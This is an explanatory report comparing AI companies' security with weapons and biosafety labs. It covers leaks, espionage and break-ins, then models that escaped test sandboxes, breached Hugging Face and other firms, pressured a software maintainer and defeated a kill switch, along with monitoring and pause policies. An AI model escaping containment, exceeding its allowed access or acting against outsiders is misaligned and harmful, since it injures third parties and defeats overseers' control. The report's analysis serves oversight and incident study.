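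Federal investigators examine weapons scientists' pasts before they are given clearances, and the scientists can go to prison for disclosing nuclear secrets. Company investigators have less access to government records, and a company can mainly threaten dismissal or a lawsuit. Clearances don't always keep spies out, since Fuchs and Hall, who both passed secrets to the Soviet Union, had permission to be at Los Alamos.

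Los Alamos has worked under deadlines, first against Germany and later for the Navy, but it has never had to sell a product. When the stand-down delayed its tests of a naval warhead, the laboratory and the Navy rearranged the schedule. An AI company's customers and researchers could leave for a rival. Oppenheimer's colloquium was also easier to protect because the people who attended it lived behind a fence, while AI researchers in San Francisco go home every evening and have some friends who work for competitors.

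## Leaks, thefts and intrusions at AI companies

Congress's auditors could demand Los Alamos's records, but nobody has that power over AI companies, so the public learns about their security failures from court cases, short company statements and reporters with inside sources. Nine cases are well enough documented to compare, not counting break-ins by AI models acting on their own.

In the table, a misconfiguration is a mistake by staff that exposes material without anyone breaking in.

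| Case | Route | What the person reached | Who found it | Time until it was public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Insider | Over 2,000 pages on chips and data centers | Google | 22 months after the first upload |
| OpenAI's internal messaging, early 2023 | Outside attack | Staff discussions of how its technology worked | Not publicly known | Over 14 months after staff learned of it |
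| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Probably an insider (an approved recipient) | Complete model weights | Internet users | None |
| Anthropic's content system, March 2026 | Misconfiguration | Information about an unannounced model | Outside researchers and reporters | Almost none once they found it |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, March 2026 | Misconfiguration | Source code of a product | An outside developer | Same day |
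| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Contractor | Use of a restricted model | Reporters | About two weeks |
| OpenAI staff accounts, July 2026 | Outside attack by bug hunters | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and reportedly internal code | The bug hunters | Nearly eight weeks |
| OpenAI conference room, September 2026 | Insider (alleged) | Possibly executives' conversations | OpenAI staff | 13 days after discovery |
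| Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | Outside attack through a supplier's software | Sales, personnel and IT systems | The intruders and, for part of it, Anthropic | Entry date not public; reported October 26 |

### Two losses in early 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff about the breach at a meeting that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times first reported it in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident, in an article the Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI then told Business Insider that it had "identified and fixed" the underlying problem.

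One of the executives' two reported reasons for keeping quiet was that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. American breach notification rules likewise mostly protect personal data, not research secrets. OpenAI was much more open about a failure that exposed customer data. In March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats and exposed some subscribers' payment details, and OpenAI published an explanation within days.

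The second reason was that executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. This is less convincing, because a private individual can sell what they steal, and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to identify the hacker. Executives may also have thought that the loss did little harm. As late as June 2024, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that her company's latest technology would probably not be very harmful to society if others obtained it. But a rival could have profited from the design details without any danger to society, and other AI companies lost the chance to check their own messaging systems. The breach also worried some OpenAI employees, one of whom wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to protect its secrets.

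Meta lost control of complete model weights at about the same time. In February 2023, it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to academics and other researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta never publicly identified the source, but somebody with approved access most likely passed the files on. Within two weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not recall those that people had already saved.

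Meta had shared LLaMA much as biologists share a bacterial strain, with colleagues who ask for it and promise to use it properly. The leak is the only one of the nine cases in which anyone is known to have obtained a leading company's full weights, and it required no break-in. The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of one of its early customers leaked a version of an older model. Even after its own leak, Meta released LLaMA's successor in July 2023 for almost anyone to download, which suggests that it had never considered the weights much of a secret.

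### The engineer at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large models. By June 2022, while working for Google, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023, still at Google, he was founding another and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

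In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* calls it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intent to benefit a foreign government, and jurors heard that Ding had applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, promising to help China catch up in computing power. Each economic espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each trade secret count up to 10, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026).

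Google was slow to notice the uploads. According to the original indictment, it first detected a suspicious one in early December 2023, while Ding was in China. Ding told a company investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google did not search his earlier activity until the end of the month, after he had resigned and it had learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. The first uploads were by then about 19 months old. The US Department of Justice announced the charges in March 2024.

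The indictment also alleged that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building in December 2023, so that Ding seemed to be at work in California when he was in China. The colleague may well have thought they were covering for someone who had extended a vacation. Security culture is a matter of habit because people who would never help a spy may do a friend this kind of favor without thinking.

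### Three lapses at Anthropic

In March 2026, a misconfigured content management system, the software a company uses to prepare its web pages, revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not yet announced. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, a group of unauthorized people reached Mythos Preview itself through access Anthropic had given a contractor. They did so on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which offered the model to a limited set of organizations.

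Outsiders brought all three incidents to public attention. Security researchers and *Fortune* found the unpublished material, a developer spotted the source code and posted about it online, and Bloomberg reported the group's access to Mythos Preview about two weeks after it began. Anthropic attributed the first two incidents to human error.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how AI companies protect the models they use internally, calls these lapses "blunders" that demonstrate a low baseline of security. That is partly fair, since nobody caught either March mistake before it became public, and a second person checking each release might have. But the people who publish web pages and software updates are probably not the people who guard the weights, so these mistakes are weak evidence of how well the weights are guarded. The exposed code was also less sensitive than it sounds. Claude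 Code runs on customers' own computers, so they already had much of the code in a compressed, hard-to-read form.

The contractor case is more serious, as is also argued in the essay. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. As far as is publicly known, the group could use the model but not copy its weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access. But the restriction failed on its first day because it depended on another company's staff, whose habits Anthropic could not easily see or change.

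### Two break-ins by small firms

On July 25, 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron used Claude, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) takes the date from the firm's own account. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes Hacktron as a small firm in India. The researchers also say they reached OpenAI's internal code repository before reporting the flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026).

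The public heard about this in mid-September. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, points out that the work was part of a bug bounty program, so the delay was not necessarily a cover-up. In such programs, companies reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and the outsiders usually wait to publish until the company has fixed them.

Cathedral, a startup that develops AI for military cybersecurity, claims to have hacked Anthropic, though the two companies disagree about how much the incident showed. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarizes a draft of Cathedral's report seen by the Washington Post. Cathedral said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems through weaknesses in other companies' business software. It said the agents could access meeting transcripts,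 salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic records of user accounts. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude, and had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). It accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug-hunting program by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research.

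Most of these statements are compatible, since Cathedral could have failed for days against Anthropic's own software and then succeeded within hours against a supplier's. The important open question is what was in the meeting transcripts. Anthropic's denial covers weights and source code, but an algorithmic secret can be a single idea that someone explained in a meeting. Salaries and job offers can also help a spy identify employees who might accept money or a new job.

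Both companies had reasons to present the incident in a particular way. Cathedral, which sells cybersecurity and had raised $160 million, could expect publicity from beating a famous company. One of its founders, a former chief data officer at the Pentagon, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic was a few weeks from selling shares to the public.

An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration concluded from the Cathedral case that Chinese hackers might not be far behind. They may well be ahead, since leading state agencies can assign far more people to a target for much longer. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, which should be enough to withstand ten professionals for several months. Hacktron and Cathedral seem to have needed much less than that, but they did not reach the weights. A company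 could therefore be at SL3 for its weights and well below it for its email and personnel files. Hacktron's account is more worrying if the code repository contained unpublished training methods.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI determined that someone had installed the device about two days before staff found it, and that its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research and dealings with governments. According to the complaint, Alfozan was not authorized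 to use the room, and cameras had recorded him near it on several earlier dates.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6 to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He will go on trial on January 20, 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). According to OpenAI, there is no evidence that he stole customer data or source code.

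Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage, but much of the public discussion assumes it. When the arrest became public, the FBI's director described the allegation as an attempt to capture communications about "super intelligence technology". Prosecutors have since pointed to frequent messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, and to one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12. They say the Saudi government first paid for his wife's and son's tickets, and a member of the Saudi military booked new ones after the airline canceled the flight. The defense replies that the man is related to Alfozan's wife by marriage and that she left because of visa problems, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

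In November, the defense told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense had no grounds to assume the investigation was complete. On November 24, a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond over prosecutors' objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The case against Wen Ho Lee at Los Alamos is a good reason to wait for the trial before judging Alfozan.

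OpenAI seems to have responded well, whatever the jury decides. Its staff found the device within about two days and had camera footage to examine. It is less clear how the company could have prevented the installation. Excluding people because of their nationality would be unwise, and The Star notes that federal and California law prohibit it. A lock that opened only for people with business in the room would have been a more direct precaution, but the public doesn't know how the room was secured.

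### Research habits or fast growth

Two questions help separate the effects of a company's research origins from those of rapid growth. The first is whether the same incident could have happened at a company in another field, such as online payments, that was growing as quickly. The second is whether the loss would have been smaller if staff had shared less with each other or with outsiders.

LLaMA is the clearest case of research habits causing a leak. Meta sent the model to hundreds of outsiders who had filled in a form, which a payments company would not do with its most expensive asset. Meta did so because researchers expect to examine and build on each other's work.

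The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI was only partly a result of the company's open research culture. Hackers break into messaging systems at all kinds of companies, but this intruder learned about the design of OpenAI's technology because employees discussed it in a shared forum. Oppenheimer's colloquium at Los Alamos also let scientists discuss their work across groups, but it took place inside a fenced site. If OpenAI had limited each discussion to the people working on that project, a break-in through one employee's account would have revealed less, though the company might also have solved problems more slowly.

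Research habits probably played a smaller part in Ding's case. Engineers at all kinds of technology companies copy files before they leave. In December 2015, Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project shortly before starting his own company, and he later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. Ding's job also gave him a legitimate reason to see some of what he took. Wide access may have let him take more, since the stolen pages covered several kinds of chip, the network and the software that connects thousands of chips. However, the public record does not show how much of this he needed for his work.

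The other six cases have little to do with science. Any company can misconfigure a website, publish the wrong files, trust a contractor too much or buy flawed business software, and these mistakes become more likely when a company adds staff, suppliers and products every month. If Alfozan did plant the recorder, he was trying to get around a restriction, which is almost the opposite of exploiting an open culture. Hacktron's entry is the hardest of the six to classify, because a chatbot account that gives an employee access to internal code is convenient for research, but software companies of all kinds now connect AI tools to their code.

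Research habits explain fewer of the known failures than one might expect, but the failures they do explain involved more valuable assets. Someone obtained complete model weights in one case and design details in another, whereas most of the ordinary mistakes exposed contact lists, product code or announcements. The usual advice about passwords and suppliers would have helped Anthropic in 2026 more than it would have helped Meta in 2023. A company that wants to protect its methods also has to decide which colleagues may discuss them, and researchers are most likely to object to that decision.

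The two cases in which research habits played the largest part happened in early 2023, and most of the ordinary ones happened in 2026. AI companies may have become less open internally over those years, but with only nine cases, the pattern could also be due to chance or to closer attention from reporters and bug hunters.

### What never becomes public

A list of known failures has a disclosure bias because it includes only incidents that somebody both noticed and made public. Successful spies go unnoticed, and a company that does notice one may not disclose it. The bias varies by route, since any visitor can see the mistake on a misconfigured website, while a seemingly loyal employee who memorizes a training method leaves no trace. The table contains only one proven case of espionage, which is almost no evidence of how common espionage is.

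Even when a company is honest, a lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose its monitoring would catch one skilled theft in four. If it had suffered five such thefts, there would be about a 24 percent chance (0.75^5) that it had noticed none of them, and its executives could truthfully say they had seen no sign of theft.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, as an invented example shows.

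| | Incidents | Noticed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Company B | 20 | 5 | 1 |

Anthropic accounts for four of the nine real cases, OpenAI for three, and Google and Meta for one each. Anthropic may have been more careless, or it may have attracted more attention because Mythos Preview was famous. A company could have half as many incidents as another but six times as many headlines. Anthropic and OpenAI also run bug-hunting programs, which make a company safer but add to its public count.

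In all nine cases, the public seems to have learned of the failure first from a reporter, a prosecutor, an outside researcher or whoever posted the files. Some of the companies helped investigators and later confirmed the facts, but none appears to have broken the news itself. How bad a company's public record looks may therefore depend more on who is watching the company than on how candid it is.

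The law requires little disclosure of stolen research. Companies listed on American exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Anthropic came under this rule when it listed its shares in November 2026. The theft of one training method might not meet that test, because the company would still have the method and its customers would notice no difference. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state, but it covers unauthorized access to weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

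Securities filings can reveal problems that companies would not otherwise mention. Anthropic wrote in its filing that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected this to continue, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic did not say how many it had caught and cannot know how many it missed. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so a similar sentence in another company's filing would not show that that company faced the same threat.

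Companies could share incidents privately with each other and with the government, which would let others learn from a failure without embarrassing the company that reported it. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked this second in importance among the priorities for AI security, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states. Several of the paper's contributors work for firms that sell security services to AI companies. Those firms would earn more from the additional audits and simulated attacks the paper calls for than from incident sharing, so there is more reason to doubt those recommendations than this one.

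Private sharing would not help with thefts that nobody notices. To estimate how many thefts it misses, a company could hire people to stage some without warning its security staff. If the staff caught five of 20, the company would have a rough detection rate of 25 percent, which would help it judge how much reassurance to take from having found few or no real thefts. Real spies may be more skilled than the people hired, so the true rate would probably be lower.

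## AI models that escaped their test environments

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies learned that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. These failures are the closest AI equivalent of a microbe escaping from a laboratory, because the companies were studying something they knew could do damage and believed they had contained it.

Most of the failures happened in cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. Testers give the model a target inside a sandbox, an isolated set of computers, and switch off some of the safeguards that the public version has to see what it can do without them. The model works as an agent, choosing and carrying out many steps on its own. As far as is publicly known, no model copied its own weights to the outside. The models' activity did reach the outside world, but it largely ended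 when the test runs did, whereas an escaped virus could keep spreading.

| Case (2026) | What reached the outside | What failed in the organization | Who investigated | From discovery to disclosure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems and took private data and code | Staff let a suspicious test continue, then restarted tests after an internal break-in | OpenAI with outside advisers; two research groups studied the agents' behavior | One day | Training pause, wider monitoring, rules for stopping tests |
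| Anthropic at Irregular, from April | Models entered three organizations' systems | Nobody checked that the supplier's test computers were offline | Anthropic and Irregular | Six days | Halt to cybersecurity tests, more monitoring, stricter checks on suppliers |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Models attacked a real website | The same | Irregular and OpenAI | Six days | Review of high-risk outside tests |
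| Meta at Irregular | A model entered an outside company's system | The same | Meta | About a week | Not public |
| Google at Irregular, May | A model entered three companies' systems | The same | Not public | About seven weeks | Not public |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Models acted against real people and a real software project | The institute allowed internet access with safeguards off | The institute | Seven days | New test protocols |
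| OpenAI, September 20 | A model got out of a restricted training environment | The upgrades made after July were insufficient | OpenAI | Six days at most | Second training pause |

### OpenAI's missed warnings

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between July 11 and 13, agents running on OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, obtained credentials and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

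OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet, both without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 5, after the agents had knocked out an internal service, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

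OpenAI fixed the flaw without asking why its agents kept trying to escape. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand that agents were cooperating, although one team had seen this in May and responders had seen it again in June. NASA had the same problem before the *Challenger* disaster. The June decision not to stop the test may have seemed more reasonable at the time, since responders presumably see many alerts that come to nothing, but stopping it would probably have caused little disruption.

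Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert, which concerned its internal systems, came on July 19, eight days after the break-in began. The two companies connected the cases on July 20 by comparing stolen credentials, and OpenAI admitted its role the next day. Hugging Face's early announcement probably helped, because OpenAI already knew of an unexplained attack to compare with its own case.

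### One supplier, four companies

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which led to unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model released harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers. The two organizations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything.

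All six runs involved test computers provided by Irregular, a three-year-old Israeli firm that tests models for several leading companies. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. Anthropic found the first suspicious runs on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and told Irregular on July 27. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) covered Meta's case in early August. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems.

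Irregular described the first three companies' incidents as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and later said Google's was part of it too. Its chief executive said the company had corrected the setup error the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. This is only slightly reassuring, because Anthropic's earliest incident was in April and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July.

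Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the episode shows a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four separate escapes would have shown something about what the models can do. Constantin is right about the cause, because the models at Irregular used a connection that should not have been there, while OpenAI's models had overcome barriers to reach Hugging Face. But each of the four companies could have checked the connection before the tests began instead of relying on Irregular. A Singapore university had similarly relied on another institute to keep its student safe from SARS.

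Companies cannot easily avoid sharing suppliers, because few organizations have the skills for this work. 凤凰网's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), which cites CNBC, quotes the head of a software startup who named only two others, METR and Apollo Research. A shared supplier's mistake can affect many companies, but the supplier can also warn them all at once. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July. Martin (2026) reported in August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the company would not say whether any other clients had the same problem. The public did not learn about Google for another six weeks.

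Anthropic's response came closest to the "just culture" that safety specialists recommend. The company said it was following a "blameless" approach and would plan its fixes as though it alone were responsible. That should make it easier for Irregular's staff to admit future mistakes.

### Internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. According to OpenAI, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), which summarizes the institute's statement, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code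 into a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off safeguards, Paubox notes, presumably to make the test realistic. It therefore relied on the models to leave real targets alone and on its monitoring to catch them if they did not. The monitoring worked well once it raised an alarm, but by then the models had acted against outsiders.

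Anthropic thought its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had explained which systems were part of the exercise. But in four of the six runs at Irregular, the model identified its target as real and continued the attack. Clearer instructions may still help, but they should not replace a disconnected network.

### Two pauses in training

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all work with the research model that had attacked Hugging Face. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. The slowdown became public on August 18, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). By August 26, when OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared, some research was slowly resuming,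 but the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI mentioned significant costs and delays but gave no figures.

OpenAI also now expects responders to pause the activity when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Responders would therefore need a good reason to let a test continue, whereas on June 27 the on-call staff let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also deciding who can stop a test and who must approve a restart.

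OpenAI says its present monitoring, which uses AI to read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. An alert also achieves little if the people who receive it let the test continue, as they did in June.

On September 20, an internal OpenAI model escaped from a restricted training environment and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) writes that the second pause happened because the upgrades made after July were inadequate. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident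 that it had better safeguards.

Delaying its most valuable product is better evidence of a company's priorities than publishing a policy. The September escape also shows that the length of a pause is weak evidence of whether the repairs worked. The same was true at Los Alamos, where a contract employee removed classified information the year after the lab's long stand-down ended.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

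On September 26, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources and covers successful and unsuccessful attempts, both in internal tests and in the real world. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm.

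Some of these tests were red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. For example, Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of experiments. Anthropic had designed those tasks so that the model could solve them only by escaping. Counting such attempts together with the attack on Hugging Face would mix deliberately provoked behavior with a real incident.

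The total should also be compared with the number of test runs, because companies carry out hundreds of thousands or more. The table applies two of Anthropic's rates to a hypothetical total of one million runs.

| What is counted | Rate | Expected in one million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to escape in tests designed to provoke them | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| Runs that led to unauthorized access to real systems | 6 in 141,006, or about 0.004% | 43 |

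A company could thus report 15,000 incidents that no outsider had noticed, and the 43 would deserve far more attention. But even the lower rate may be misleading. Anthropic counted 141,006 runs in which a model might have obtained internet access, and the sandbox was probably sealed in many of them. If only 1,000 runs had an open connection, six intrusions would be a rate of 0.6 percent, about 140 times as high. This rate is the best guide to what happens when containment fails, but Anthropic has not published the number of runs with an open connection, which is needed to calculate it.

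The choice of what to count also matters. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. That could count as one incident or as 700. A useful public count would separate provoked from unprovoked attempts, show how many reached an outside system, and give the number of runs for each. Biologists' counts of laboratory releases also lack a good denominator.

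### A virologist's complaint

In October 2026, the virologist Angela Rasmussen published *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, a satire that retells the AI incidents as virus leaks from competing laboratories. The laboratories boast about how dangerous their viruses are, admit to one leak after another, and continue to regulate themselves. Rasmussen writes that real virology, by contrast, is "regulated at the institutional, local, federal, and sometimes international level" and that virologists "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks".

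Rasmussen's complaint is strongest on containment before work begins. A biologist who plans to alter a dangerous virus with NIH money has to satisfy a local committee that the precautions fit the hazard. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had a highly capable unreleased model practice attacks with less supervision than it gives the models it sells, because the monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that would have made the model refuse, since it wanted to measure what the model could do. But the monitors could have run without affecting the result.

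OpenAI has since moved toward the biologists' approach. It now requires this monitoring whenever models above a certain capability level use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning, and for more uses of its next, stronger class of models. These tiers resemble biosafety levels, except that OpenAI itself decides which level applies.

Biosafety levels would not be enough on their own, because AI agents, unlike microbes, can look for a way out. If each of 20,000 agents independently has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in a sandbox, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 percent (1 − 0.9999^20,000). OpenAI's agents also shared what they found. An escape may be an accident from the company's point of view, but preventing it requires the independent layers of defense that security specialists use against human attackers.

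Laboratories also have a stronger duty to report than AI developers do, since they must tell the government immediately if a select agent escapes containment. According to 凤凰网, the founder of a data company told CNBC that AI developers had no legal obligation to disclose their test incidents. California's new law covers some serious incidents, but it would not have required a public account of these test incidents.

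Even so, most of the companies disclosed their incidents faster than some biologists who did have a legal duty to report. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, and Anthropic took six days to publish incidents that the victims had not noticed. Texas A&M took more than a year to report a *Brucella* infection, and only after an outside group asked. Google took seven weeks, which is harder to defend because three other companies had already made the same problem public. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI had published, and OpenAI and Meta later learned of theirs from Irregular. A rule requiring prompt reporting to a common body would make such discoveries depend less on luck and goodwill.

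The companies have the weakest case on independent inquiry. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for six days, and gave them more than a thousand unedited records of what the agents had done. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. But OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies. METR also acknowledged that wanting to keep good relationships with companies, and to avoid discouraging them from inviting investigators in future, affected some of its judgments while drafting.

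METR explained what the agents did, but nobody independent has publicly explained why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on June 27. The US Chemical Safety Board answered that kind of question about the explosion at Texas Tech. Alabama has opened an investigation, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), a machine-written summary. The state's investigation may go further.

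Rasmussen overstates her case when she writes that the AI companies did nothing to improve safety. OpenAI paused training, and Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests within hours of finding a problem. She also makes virology sound safer than its record suggests. A US military laboratory shipped live anthrax for 12 years without noticing, the CDC investigated its own accidents in 2014, and the public still has no full account of what happened at Fort Detrick. Privately funded research on germs that are not select agents can fall outside much of the federal oversight she describes.

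The accidents on record still support her main point about who can make a laboratory stop. CDC halted Texas A&M's select agent work over the university's failures, and the university needed CDC's approval to resume it. OpenAI itself decided when to pause its training and will decide when the repairs are good enough.

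## What AI company staff report about security

Employees can see things that an outside investigator has to ask about, such as who shares a password or skips a check when a deadline is close. Some have taken a risk by describing what they saw to researchers, their board or the public. Since 2024, OpenAI has dismissed at least five researchers for allegedly mishandling information, and four of them have publicly disputed the company's reasons.

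### Gladstone's 200 experts

The US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, to report on the national security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and published its findings in March 2024. It quoted employees' concerns without naming them or their companies (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*). One person complained of a lax approach to safety, and another feared that their company could not contain a very capable system. Gladstone wrote that many technical staff privately thought their companies could not resist a sustained campaign of theft by a sophisticated attacker.

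That June, Gladstone's founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that AI company employees worked on their laptops at Starbucks, and that some ran experiments with models on laptops without proper supervision. At one company, a security official reportedly said there was no need to worry about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembled the company's own.

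The official's reasoning was poor, since a government that had stolen a model might use it without showing it to anyone. But the newspaper got the story from Gladstone, which had heard it from an insider describing a conversation between two other people. Edouard Harris then claimed that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but the article gave no evidence. The café story is also hard to judge, because the risk from a laptop in a café depends on whether it holds anything sensitive or is logged in to a training cluster.

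Neither article reports how Gladstone chose its 200 experts or how many of them worked at AI companies. Jeremie Harris called the firm a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organizations would avoid catastrophe, so worried people were probably overrepresented. If the leading companies had 5,000 technical staff between them and only 2 percent thought security was bad, that would still be 100 people, enough to supply an alarming report with sincere quotations. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some insiders were worried, but we can't infer much from them about how many.

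The State Department said Gladstone's assessment did not represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. In 2023, it had told members of Congress that it was rethinking what it published, given how China might use it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment.

### RAND's 17 interviews

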